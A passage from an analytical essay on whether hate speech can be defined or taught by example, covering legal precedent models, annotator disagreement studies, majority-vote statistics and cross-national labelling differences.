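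Suppose a panel considers a post with two reasons for removal, r1 and r2, and one reason for keeping it, k1. If the panel removes the post because of r2, it shows that r2 outweighs every reason for keeping the post, which here is only k1. Later moderators may decide as they like, as long as their decisions don't imply that k1 outweighs r2.

The next post has only r2 and k1. Since k1 is the only reason to keep it, a moderator who kept it would be ranking k1 above r2. That would contradict the panel, so the post must come down. Another post has r2, k1 and k2. A moderator may keep this one by citing k2, because ranking k2 above r2 is consistent with the panel's ranking of r2 above k1. A moderator may also remove it because of r2, so the precedent leaves the case open. But a moderator may not keep it because of k1 alone.

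If the panel gave no reason, moderators have to fall back on what Horty calls the result model. A past removal binds them only if the new post has every factor for removal that the old one had, and no factor for keeping it up that the old one lacked. The post with r2 and k1 lacks the insult, r1, so the verdict doesn't settle it.

| Reason the panel gave for the removal | Post with r2 and k1 | Post with r1 and k1 |
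|---|---|---|
| the dehumanising comparison (r2) | must come down | open |
| the insult (r1) | open | must come down |
| both together | open | open |
| none | open | open |

The post and the panel's verdict are the same in every row, so any extra guidance moderators get comes from the reason. The reason amounts to part of a definition, namely that a dehumanising comparison is hate speech even if the author belongs to the targeted group.

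Later judges can also narrow the reason given for a decision. Mullins imagines a court ruling that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry a dog, on the ground that the dog was an assistance animal. A later court, dealing with an unleashed assistance dog, notices that the first dog was leashed and reads the earlier decision as covering only leashed assistance dogs. Mullins proves that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, and the stated reasons no longer bind anyone. Horty regards such rereading as disguised overruling. Mullins calls it a constrained kind of overruling and looks for limits that would keep stated reasons worth having. In the moderation case, a later panel could note that the original post also contained an insult, and so move from the first row of the table to the third.

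Someone also has to list the factors before the model can start, and decide which side each one favours. A person who thinks the speaker's identity is irrelevant would leave out k1. Someone must then decide whether the absence of a factor favours the other side. In Mullins's example of a trade secrets dispute, bribing the other company's employee counts against the defendant, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in the defendant's favour. Similarly, the absence of a slur need not be a reason to keep a post.

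Most datasets of labeled posts used to train software record only a text and a verdict. Models of legal reasoning have often been similarly limited. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) extends an existing way of modelling legal classifiers, which describes each case only by its facts, by adding the rules that led to each case's outcome.

Horty's model still partly supports advocates of examples, because it leaves undecided the case of a post that quotes in order to condemn. The panel has ranked two reasons against each other, and nobody has to know in advance how either compares with reasons that haven't come up yet. The hidden definition is therefore only partial, and each decision adds to it.

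### A hidden rule or an intuition

The American legal scholars Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin doubt that past cases constrain anyone in this way. In *Demystifying Legal Reasoning*, they argue that appeals to similarity come down to general rules, perception or intuition.

They argue that an example does not by itself constrain a moderator's decision. A moderator removes the pickpocketing post because it is like the German one, and a colleague asks what makes them alike. If the moderator answers that sarcastic claims about immigrants' criminality count as attacks, he or she has applied a rule, and the German post was only its source. If the moderator can only say that the two posts feel alike, the verdict rests on intuition, and another moderator to whom they feel different has been just as faithful to the precedent.

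Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman argue in *Analogy Expertise and Experience* that a lawyer's analogies are neither arbitrary nor disguised lawmaking, because people perceive similarities on the basis of knowledge, experience and training. This seems right about how experts think, but examples can still carry hidden definitions, since on Schauer and Spellman's own account the lawyer's analogies embody categories the lawyer already has. Two moderators with different training would then see different resemblances, and neither could learn why from the file of examples.

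Horty's ranking of reasons is a better reply. A moderator has to remove the post with r2 and k1 to avoid contradicting the panel, but a new factor could still change the outcome, so the moderator is following neither an intuition nor a complete rule. In *AARM Wrestling*, Rigoni discusses a related objection, that researchers have built systems that reason from legal cases without representing the law as rules. Critics may say that such systems follow a rule anyway, but if any consistent way of sorting cases counts as following a rule, then it is trivially true that examples carry rules, and that doesn't tell us whether anyone could write them down.

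### Four qualities out of five

Brown has argued that the things people call hate speech share only a family resemblance. He and Sinclair have since tried to say how much resemblance is enough. Their work helps show what happens to an account based on examples when it is meant for other people to use.

Brown and Sinclair (2023), in *Prototypical Examples of Hate Speech*, start from cases that almost everyone accepts, including Matsuda's. They compare a new example with these in five respects: target, style, message, act and effect. The new example is also hate speech if it has enough similarities in at least four of the five. They call this the global resemblance test. The book's opening chapter adds that the new example should resemble the accepted ones as closely as those resemble each other, and that anyone applying the test must consider what society can reasonably expect the concept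 to do.

"At least four of five" is a rule. It could be written as a list of six alternatives: all five similarities, or all but one of them, with a different one missing each time. The choice of four also matters. The phrase "white devil", used by a black speaker, resembles racist slurs in its target, since it picks people out by race, and in its style and message. People who follow Matsuda would probably deny that it resembles them in act or effect, so it would fail the test unless they conceded one of the two. With a threshold of three it would pass without either concession, and with five it would need both. In *Attacks against Groups* (2023), another chapter of the book, Brown and Sinclair argue for counting what they call reverse attacks, in which members of groups usually seen as victims attack groups usually seen as perpetrators. So the test is not neutral in the dispute about attacks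 on majorities.

The list of accepted cases also affects the result. If it contained only racial slurs, the cases would be very similar, and a new case would have to resemble them closely. But the everyday concept, as Brown and Sinclair describe it, also has Holocaust denial among its standard cases, and Holocaust denial can be scholarly in tone and contain no slurs. Including it makes the accepted cases more varied, so a new case doesn't have to resemble them as closely.

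To their credit, Brown and Sinclair publish the threshold, the five qualities and the starting cases, so a critic can attack each of them separately. The test also leaves a good deal to judgment, since someone has to decide whether two messages are similar enough to count. But family resemblance did not make rules unnecessary, because Brown and Sinclair still needed one for two people to reach the same verdict.

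### Whether there has to be a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith go further than the other critics. They argue that wherever people can learn a moral concept from examples, the things it applies to must have something in common that one could in principle describe without using moral words. Their target is particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. The argument applies equally well to hate speech:

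1. People learn the concept from a limited number of cases.
2. They then apply it to cases they have never met, and other people can follow them.
3. If the original cases had no descriptive pattern in common, they would give no clue about the next one.
4. So there is a descriptive pattern, and learning the concept means picking it up.

John McDowell claimed that a person who doesn't understand why hateful speech hurts might see thousands of verdicts and find no pattern in them. A defender of McDowell can reply that other people recognize such speech by a reaction they share. But people have that reaction to particular words, speakers and situations. If they consistently react the same way, something about those situations must cause the reaction, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith would say that this shared cause is the pattern.

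The third step is less secure than it looks, because a moderator could judge most new posts from similar ones even if no single description fitted them all. No formula describes the coast of Norway, yet someone with a map marking several thousand points as land or sea can usually guess which a new point is from the points nearest to it. The same method could work for posts if similar ones mostly get the same verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith might call even that a pattern, though a much weaker one than their conclusion suggests. The method also depends on an agreed measure of similarity. On a map, that measure is distance, but Goodman argued that for things like posts someone has to choose it.

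Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, can reply without denying the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes his view that there may be some moral principles, but sound moral thinking does not depend on having a supply of them. For a person with good moral sense they are "at best crutches", and may even lead them into error. Particularists typically add that the same fact can count against an act in one case and in its favour in another. A slur from a stranger makes a message worse, while the same slur between friends who have reclaimed it may express solidarity. Dancy's reply answers the claim that moderators must have a definition in mind before they can learn from examples, but not the claim that the examples follow some criterion whether or not the moderators are aware of it.

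The philosopher Tsu defends what he calls the shapeless thesis, that the things a moral word applies to have no common shape in natural terms. He finds no compelling argument against it from Jackson and his colleagues. He also thinks particularists are committed to the thesis. On his reading, they can't accept that there is a common shape and merely call it unnecessary, as Dancy's more cautious version allows.

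Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that people pick up a pattern, it might depend on thousands of details about words, speakers, audiences and history, each of which matters only in combination with others. People recognise a friend's face, presumably by some pattern in its proportions, but nobody could describe the friend in measurements well enough for a stranger to pick him out of a crowd. A pattern too complex to write down is not a definition that anyone could apply. The best reply for those who would teach by examples is therefore to accept that there is a criterion but deny that trying to write it out would help moderators.

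The reply helps the trainer more than it helps the user whose post was removed. The user is still subject to the pattern, and is less able to contest a criterion that nobody can state than one printed in a policy. The reply also doesn't show that a short definition is useless, since a rule can be wrong about the details and still give the right verdict on most posts. Measuring how often it does requires verdicts that people accept as correct, and judges who have learned different patterns will not accept the same ones.

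## What disagreement between annotators shows

Annotators often disagree about what counts as hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labeled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and their kappa was 0.50 across several languages and countries. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset whose annotators chose between similar labels.

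There are three ways to explain such figures:

- Error: the annotators share a concept, but some of them misread posts, get tired or click the wrong button.
- Unclear material: the post lacks context, or the instructions don't cover it, and annotators fill the gap differently.
- Different concepts: the annotators understand both the post and the instructions, and still draw the line in different places.

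Annotators may disagree because they make errors, because the material is unclear, or because they have different concepts, and each explanation predicts something different. Written definitions can help with error and unclear material. If annotators have different concepts, better wording will at most get them to apply someone else's.

| Test | Error | Unclear material | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
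| Ask the same person again | the verdict often changes | the verdict may change | the verdict stays the same |
| Add context or clearer instructions | little effect | disagreement shrinks | disagreement remains |
| Predict verdicts from attitudes or experience | doesn't work | works if people fill gaps by habit | works |

No single test can settle whether an annotator is making mistakes or has a different concept of hate speech. A moderator who doesn't know what triple brackets around a Jewish name mean will make the same mistake every time, and so look like someone with a different concept.

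### Asking the same person twice

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that researchers should check whether annotators agree with themselves over time. It gives the example of two people who may have different favourite ice cream flavours, but who should each give the same answer next week. The paper reports no known earlier work on hate speech annotation that had checked this.

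*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measures how often people contradict themselves when they rate the same comment more than once. It draws on a collection of 1.8 million online comments that Google's Jigsaw unit had asked people to rate as toxic or not, which includes about 100,000 labels from people who rated a comment repeatedly. On comments that 55 to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time.

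Gordon and colleagues assume that everyone has a usual verdict on a comment and departs from it with some probability p. Two answers from one person differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so

2 × p × (1 − p) = 0.29

which gives a p of about 0.176. If 60% of the labels on a comment say "toxic", the share of people whose usual verdict is "toxic" is then

(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

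Even without slips, 35% of people would still reject the label, and two people chosen at random would disagree about the comment 45% of the time instead of 48%. The drop is small because slips also make people agree by accident.

However, the same 29% could have a very different explanation. Suppose some raters have no settled view and answer as if tossing a coin, while the rest always give the same answer. Raters in the first group contradict themselves half the time, so they must be 58% of the total. Another 31% firmly think the comment is toxic, and only 11% firmly think it isn't. Most of the disagreement would then come from people who can't decide, which suggests that the comment is unclear or is a borderline case of a concept the raters share.

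Asking each person twice can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking four times could, because people would split their answers evenly in about 13% of cases if Gordon and colleagues are right, and in about 22% if many raters are answering at random. The researchers warn against treating every change of mind as a mistake, since a fact-checker may give a different verdict after noticing a different part of the article on a second reading.

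### Missing context and vague words

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 Americans, who rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. This overstates how divided people are, because the researchers deliberately included many comments like those that had divided raters in a pilot, and because a difference between "not at all" and "slightly" counts as disagreement.

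One of the most divisive comments began "So you don't want money.... Just free college" and then asked whether the other person believed that only black people had been slaves. It was evidently a reply, but the raters did not see the message it answered, so they may have disagreed about whether the writer was a racist arguing with a student or a student arguing with a racist.

Context can change how people judge a remark. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite a 1996 experiment by Gloria Cowan and Cyndi Hodge on hateful remarks. People found a remark made in public more offensive when the target argued back, but one made in private more offensive when the target did not respond. This doesn't show that context makes people agree. To test that, researchers would have to show the same comments to similar groups with and without the surrounding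 conversation, and compare the disagreement within each group.

Annotators may also disagree because the question is unclear. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". Of those asked about "hateful", 55% mentioned insults and about 40% attacks on someone's identity. Someone who thinks mainly of insults and someone who thinks mainly of racism can label a rude comment about a footballer differently even if they agree about everything in it. Even among comments that all five raters in the main survey found toxic, the raters chose the same set of reasons, such as "threat" or "insult", for only 0.4%.

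Different instructions can produce disagreement between whole datasets. *Explain the Flag* (2026) had annotators relabel existing English, French and Greek datasets using its own definition of hate speech, and found that the new labels generally agreed poorly with the old ones. The English and French datasets seem to have used a narrower definition, while the Greek one covered offensive speech in general.

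*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain is between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with the third expected if it were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels. The paper treats this as a dispute about values. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the instructions didn't explain where offensiveness ends and hatred begins, or if annotators were careless, since they would make most of their mistakes near a boundary.

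### Who the annotators are

Disagreement is not only carelessness, because knowing who the annotators are helps to predict their verdicts. Kumar and colleagues calculated how each characteristic changed the odds that a person would rate a random comment as at least moderately toxic, with the other characteristics held constant. The last column of the table applies each change to a comment that the comparison group would flag 40% of the time.

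| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Chance of flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | religion not important | 1.84 | 55% |
| LGBTQ+ | not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 52% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | has not | 1.48 | 50% |
| Parent | not a parent | 1.33 | 47% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | non-minority | 1.13 | 43% |
| Conservative | liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 41% |
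| Has witnessed toxic content | has not | 0.78 | 34% |

These differences are real but modest, and no single one predicts an individual's verdict well. Kumar and colleagues asked participants about their experiences of harassment after they had rated the comments, so the comments may have influenced what they remembered. A higher chance of flagging a comment also doesn't imply a different concept of toxicity. Someone who has been harassed may share everyone else's concept but apply the word to milder comments.

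People can also agree that a comment is toxic but disagree on what to do about it. In the same survey, 30% of people would not have removed any of the comments from the internet, and about a tenth of those people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found much stronger effects by separating posts by type and asking annotators about their beliefs. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts: five containing swear words, five in African American English and five expressing prejudice against Black people, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The participants also answered questionnaires, including one that measured whether they denied racial inequality or resented minorities.

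People who scored high on that questionnaire tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). People who thought hate speech does serious harm tended to rate them as more racist (0.53). For the posts in African American English, the correlation between racial attitudes and ratings of racism was only 0.09, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found weaker effects in the same direction for the anti-Black posts.

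Sap and colleagues deliberately gave no definition, so we can't tell from their results whether one would have narrowed the gap. The disagreement is predictable, but that doesn't prove that both sides have a legitimate concept of racism. Someone who thinks there is one correct concept can say that people who deny racial inequality make predictable errors because they are biased. Whether to call this bias or a different concept is partly a moral question, so correlations can't settle it.

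Sang and Stanton's study supports less than they claim. They asked 170 people to judge posts against statements such as "This post encourages violence", and compared younger with older raters and people with different personalities. But they used only two posts, one hateful and one neutral, and only 27 of the raters fell outside the youngest age group. The age groups related the statements to the underlying dimensions in the same way and gave similar baseline answers. They differed only in how widely their answers scattered around this pattern, which error or uncertainty could explain at least as well as different concepts of hate speech.

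### What a majority vote hides

Suppose that 60% of people would flag a post as hate speech, and a researcher picks five annotators at random. The panel flags the post if at least three of them do:

P(flag) = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

A second panel of five, drawn in the same way, reaches the same verdict if both flag the post or both pass it:

P(same verdict) = 0.683² + 0.317² = 0.567

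The two panels agree 57% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected if each decided by coin flip. Voting is much more reliable when annotators are less divided.

| Share of people who would flag the post | Chance that a panel of five flags it | Chance that two panels agree | Chance that two individuals agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 57% | 52% |
| 70% | 84% | 73% | 58% |
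| 80% | 94% | 89% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% | 82% |

Hiring more annotators makes the majority label more repeatable. If 60% of people would flag a post, a panel of 101 would flag it about 98% of the time, and two such panels would agree in about 96% of cases. But 40% of people would still think the label wrong. Researchers can see this split if they keep the individual labels and collect enough of them. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a paper on polarization among annotators, uses one dataset with 123 ratings for each item. With that many ratings, the measured share of people flagging the post would usually fall between 51% and 69%. With only five, the ratings would be unanimous about 9% of the time, which would hide the split.

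Gordon and colleagues measured how disagreement between annotators affects the scores of software that detects toxic comments. They used ROC AUC, the probability that the software ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is guessing. A hypothetical program that always predicted the majority label would score 1 against those labels but 0.73 against each annotator's usual verdict. A real program's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73 with the same change in labels.

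Annotators also disagreed about misinformation. When 26 online workers judged whether articles about climate were credible, a program that always gave the majority verdict would have matched only 63% of their individual verdicts. The figure was 91% for recognising objects in photographs and over 99% for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence used. The climate result comes from only 50 articles, and credibility is a looser question than truth.

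Some researchers settle disagreements in a way that assumes one annotator is wrong. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a 2020 contest for software that detects hate speech, in which two annotators sometimes contradicted each other. For English and German posts, the organisers used the label from the "more reliable" annotator, meaning the one whose earlier labels overlapped more with other people's. An annotator who shared Mari Matsuda's view that a history of oppression matters, in a group that mostly rejected it, would tend to be overruled, however consistent their labels were.

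### The case for training

Defenders of written definitions reply that these figures mostly come from people who received little guidance. Trained annotators agree much more often. For *HateCheck* (2020), a set of sentences for testing hate speech software, researchers trained ten annotators and had five of them label each of 3,901 cases. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a Hindi version, reports 0.95 for two doctoral students with extensive guidelines.

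Annotators also agree more on narrower questions. In the 2026 study of tweets, their average kappa was 0.67 when they judged whether hateful tweets were violent, compared with 0.50 for the three-way choice. This supports splitting hate speech into parts that people can check one at a time.

The very high figures are largely due to the material, though. Researchers wrote the *HateCheck* sentences so that each would have a clear answer, then removed 173 cases because annotators had disagreed about them or about others built from the same templates. Ordinary posts are harder to label. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of experienced moderators in one Reddit community, whose kappa on real comments was 0.46, the same as for HateXplain. Training doesn't always remove differences between groups either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a finding that amateurs labeled more text as hate speech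 than experts did, even when both had been trained.

*Hatemoji* (2021), a similar test set about hateful uses of emoji, gives rare evidence of why trained people disagree. Three annotators with detailed guidelines labeled 3,930 cases. The researchers reviewed the 289 cases that annotators had disagreed on or that someone had called unrealistic, and interviewed each annotator individually. They traced 119 of these cases (41%) to ambiguous or unrealistic wording and replaced them. But because the interviews were meant to separate faulty cases from annotator error, there was no category for an annotator who understood the case and the guidelines and still disagreed.

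Sang and Stanton object that training annotators increases agreement but loses meaningful differences between people. A platform can answer that this is the purpose of training. It wants its moderators to apply its policy whether they like it or not, much as a football league wants referees to apply the offside rule. That is a good reason to train moderators, but users who haven't had the training may still reject the platform's concept.

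### Keeping the disagreement

Other researchers now treat disagreement as information instead of trying to get rid of it, a change that *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes as a "perspectivist turn". A dataset can record that 60% of annotators flagged a post, or a program can learn to predict each annotator's verdict separately. *Jury Learning* takes the second approach, letting whoever runs the program choose a jury, for example one with more women and Black jurors on a question about harassment. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed. Whoever runs the program still has to decide who should judge, but the method makes them do so openly.

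Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements has compared programs that learn from annotators' disagreements. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) reports on the third edition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The winning team gave a language model examples of each annotator's past labels, which greatly improved its predictions, while information such as age and gender made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li et al., 2025) describes the second-placed system, which used a similar method with ten examples per annotator.

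This suggests that people have fairly stable criteria of their own, which their past verdicts reveal better than their demographic group does. Two earlier results on toxicity are consistent with this. Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting Jigsaw's toxicity detector to each person improved its accuracy by 86%, compared with only 22% for adjusting it to each demographic group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found that asking annotators about their experiences online reduces the need to ask about their demographics.

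The gains in the 2025 competition varied by dataset. In the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, always guessing the most common label gave the wrong answer for an individual 31.6% of the time. The winners reduced this to 28.9%, and no other team did significantly better than guessing. Programs did far better on two small datasets in which the same four people labeled everything and explained each label. Every annotator in the final test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a program can predict how a new person would label something.

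Newer work on hate speech is less encouraging. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tried three ways to recover what majority voting had discarded from HateXplain, including a model with a separate output for each annotator, and all three failed. That model's accuracy was only 0.245 on offensive posts that annotators had disagreed about. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* proposes grouping annotators by how often they agree, so that a model learns a few shared viewpoints instead of hundreds of individual ones.

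### How much each explanation covers

Gordon and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from error. Their ideal program gets 0.697 on toxicity when scored against every individual label, slips included, and 0.734 when the estimated slips are removed. Slips therefore account for 0.037 of its 0.303 shortfall from a perfect score, or about 12%. The same calculation gives about 27% for climate articles and 2% for adult content. Error is probably a minor cause of disagreement about toxicity, although this estimate assumes that everyone has a usual verdict.

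That assumption matters even more for the other two explanations. If Gordon and colleagues' model is right, about 67% of disagreements on comments that 60% of raters flag would be between people whose usual verdicts are opposite. If most raters are instead equally likely to flag such a comment or not, only 14% would be between people with firm and opposite views, and unclear material or a blurred boundary could explain nearly all the rest.

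Differing concepts are the most plausible explanation for disagreement when a post concerns something people already disagree about. In the larger of Sap and colleagues' two studies, measured by number of raters, racial attitudes account for about a third of the variation between people in how racist they found the anti-Black posts (0.57² ≈ 0.33), but less than 1% for the posts in African American English. The share of disagreement due to each cause therefore depends heavily on the kind of post, and an average for "hate speech" would mean little. A platform could estimate these shares for its own disputed posts by asking the same moderators about each one four times, some weeks apart, and showing half of the moderators the surrounding conversation.

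## How the concepts change between communities and countries

Annotators who work for the same researcher often disagree about hate speech, so people in different countries or on different websites may disagree even more. Some writers conclude that each community has its own concept of hate speech, and that there is no single concept for a definition or a set of examples to convey.

Berezin and colleagues take a similar view of toxic speech, which they define as speech that an audience perceives as breaking its norms and that causes it stress. On their account, an obscene insult in Chinese isn't toxic when it reaches someone who can't read Chinese, however hostile the sender was, while a flirtatious joke can be toxic even if the sender meant it as a compliment. They add that swearing signals solidarity in some cultures, and that in others a mild slight to a teacher or an elder causes more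 trouble than profanity.

The argument for teaching moderators each community's own concepts is that communities enforce different categories, and nobody can judge from outside all of them which is correct. A platform that teaches a single concept of hate speech is therefore imposing one community's concept, most likely that of its own head office, on everyone else. On this view, a moderator who handles posts from Singapore should learn from the verdicts of Singaporeans.

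A shared definition is still possible. "Illegally parked" depends on local law but means the same thing in every city, and Berezin and colleagues' definition of toxic speech works the same way. But their definition doesn't help a moderator much, because it amounts to an instruction to find out what local people object to.

It is also unclear who "people here" are. In Matsuda's example of the noose, the white workers and their black colleague belonged to the same workplace. Going by the workers' reaction, the noose may have been a joke, but their colleague's reaction would make it hate speech. Berezin and colleagues let whoever measures toxicity choose a community, a subgroup or one person as the audience, and ask only that they declare the choice. Their theory therefore gives no reason to define concepts by community rather than by subgroup or person. If communities have concepts of their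 own, their members should agree with one another noticeably more than with outsiders.

### Thresholds, scales and missing knowledge

Communities can also share a concept but make different decisions. Suppose the moderators of two forums would give every post the same hostility rating from 0 to 10, but one forum removes posts rated 4 or more and the other only those rated 7 or more. They disagree about every post in between, yet the stricter forum removes everything the other does. If instead one forum cares mainly about insults about race and the other about insults about religion, each will remove posts that the other keeps.

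Forums that differ only in their thresholds can share one written definition, but forums that rate posts on different scales need different definitions or examples. If a forum's moderators don't recognise a slur, someone can explain it to them without changing their concept.

### Which groups the definitions protect

In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions of hate speech from laws, platform policies, Wikipedia, research papers and dictionaries. Three annotators marked the components of each one, such as religion as a target or violence as an act. They marked a component only if the word for it or a derivative appeared, so a definition that mentions "hurt" did not count as mentioning "harm". The comparison therefore exaggerates some differences in meaning.

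The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because more than half of it (278 definitions) consists of the policies of nine technology companies, each in about 31 languages. Of about 30 research papers, 17 took their definition from another paper, a law or a platform. Only the 116 laws belong to particular countries. Race, religion, nationality and ethnicity are among the most frequent components of the laws' definitions. Gender and disability are among the five most frequent components in the platforms' policies but not in the laws.

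Korre and colleagues give the example of a set of tweets in Levantine Arabic, which people speak in Syria, Jordan and Israel, among other places. The researchers who labeled the tweets took their definition of hate speech from an American encyclopedia of constitutional law.

| Source of the definition | Groups it names |
|---|---|
| American encyclopedia | race, colour, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender, sexual orientation |
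| Israeli law | race, colour, ethnicity, religion |
| Jordanian law | race, ethnicity, religion |
| Syrian law | race |

A tweet that vilifies gay people is hate speech under the American definition but not under any of the three laws. The definitions differ in the kind of speech they cover rather than in how severe it must be, so a more vicious version of the tweet would still fall outside the Syrian definition. However, the laws show what legislators decided to punish, not what most Syrians would call hateful.

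### The same posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared how people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged the same 1,580 English posts. All the annotators first read the United Nations' definition of hate speech and some examples on which the five countries had agreed in a pilot. Five people from each country judged each post, and the study counted the majority's judgment as their country's.

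All five countries labeled 56.2% of the posts the same way. On another 25.5%, one country disagreed with the other four, and on the remaining 18% the countries split three to two. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of the posts, despite the shared definition.

Most of this disagreement would exist without national differences. The researchers pooled the 25 labels on each post and drew two mixed panels of five at random. These panels disagreed on 19% of the posts, compared with 21% for panels from two different countries. This probably understates the effect of nationality, because the mixed panels contain national differences too. A fairer test would compare two panels from the same country, which takes at least ten annotators per country for every post.

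Agreement also varied widely between pairs of countries. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of the posts, more than the random panels did, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0%. Countries that differ more on an index of cultural distance tended to agree less (a correlation of −0.66 across the ten pairs). But agreement within each country was low. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. So there is some evidence of national tendencies, but little evidence that people within Singapore or within South Africa share a single concept.

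Some of the posts that divided the countries depend on local knowledge:

| Post | Called it hate speech | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sneer at someone's education, using a British slur for Travellers | Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | Australia |
| Remark about "special treatment", using a slur for Aboriginal Australians | Australia, Britain, South Africa | Singapore, United States |
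| Joke about trees in Harlem that likens black people to apes | Australia, Britain, Singapore, United States | South Africa |

The Australian and Singaporean panels each flagged a post that the other passed, which can't be explained by one panel being stricter. But Singaporeans who had never seen the Australian slur may have missed the insult, and South Africans may not have known that Harlem is a historically black district of New York. Each panel had only five people, so any one of these verdicts could also have been due to chance.

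Local knowledge seems to matter generally, though. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing, largely American collection and gathered 600 from Australian, British, Singaporean and South African sources. Their figures imply that, among posts from the American collection labelled hate speech in at least one of two countries, about 67% were labelled hate speech in both, compared with only about 51% for the local posts.

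The researchers also tested, for each pair of countries, whether one country flagged posts that the other passed more often than the reverse. This was true of eight of the ten pairs, as we would expect if countries had different thresholds. But the test doesn't show that thresholds explain most of the disagreement. The two countries in a pair disagreed on about 335 posts on average, and even a split of 186 to 149 would be statistically significant. If countries differed only in their thresholds and nobody made mistakes, the split would be 335 to 0.

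Two of the researchers then read 400 of the disputed posts and suggested why countries had disagreed. They attributed 44% to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 38% to subjectivity, such as "personal bias" on divisive topics. These explanations were guesses, since the researchers hadn't asked the annotators, and the two researchers at first agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.56).

### Where harassment begins

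For the Pew Research Center survey *Crossing the Line*, Smith and Duggan (2018) asked 4,151 American adults at what point a quarrel becomes online harassment. Each person read one of four stories. In one, David offends a friend in a private chat, and the friend forwards the conversation to others, one of whom makes it public. In another, Julie posts her opinion on a controversial political issue. The table gives the share of readers who considered each event harassment.

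| Event | David's story | Julie's story |
|---|---|---|
| The first disagreement | 5% | 3% |
| The friend forwards the private chat | 48% | |
| Someone posts the chat publicly | 54% | |
| A popular blogger shares the post | | 17% |
| Unkind messages | 72% | 43% |
| Vulgar messages | 82% | 85% |
| Sexual images made from the victim's photos | | 84% |
| Phone number and address posted online | 85% | |
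| Threats | 85% | 85% |

Women were more likely than men to see harassment at each later step of Julie's story: 24% of women against 9% of men for the blogger, 50% against 35% for the unkind messages, and about nine in ten against eight in ten for the vulgar messages, images and threats. Both sexes put the events in roughly the same order, which suggests that they share a scale and that women set a lower threshold.

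People also call some messages harassment without wanting the platform to act on them. Of those who read Julie's story, 43% thought the unkind messages were harassment, but only 20% thought the platform should have stepped in. For the vulgar messages, the figures were 85% and 66%. A platform that removed everything most people call harassment would go further than many of them want.

A threshold can't explain why 72% of the people who read David's story counted the unkind messages as harassment, but only 43% of those who read Julie's did. The researchers assigned the stories at random, so the two groups should have been much alike, and the gap is far larger than the margin of error of about 5.5 points for each group. Readers were probably reacting to what had happened before the messages arrived. Strangers wrote to David because someone had exposed a private conversation, while Julie had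 chosen to post in public. A definition of harassment based only on the messages would leave this out, and so would examples that recorded only their text.

The survey covered one country, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would order the events in the same way.

### Fact-checkers and the same claim

Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on the country it is made in, so verdicts on misinformation ought to vary less than verdicts on hate speech or harassment. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared fact-checks by two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, from January 2016 to August 2022. Of the 11,639 claims that Snopes checked, 749 matched one that PolitiFact had checked. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of these (70%).

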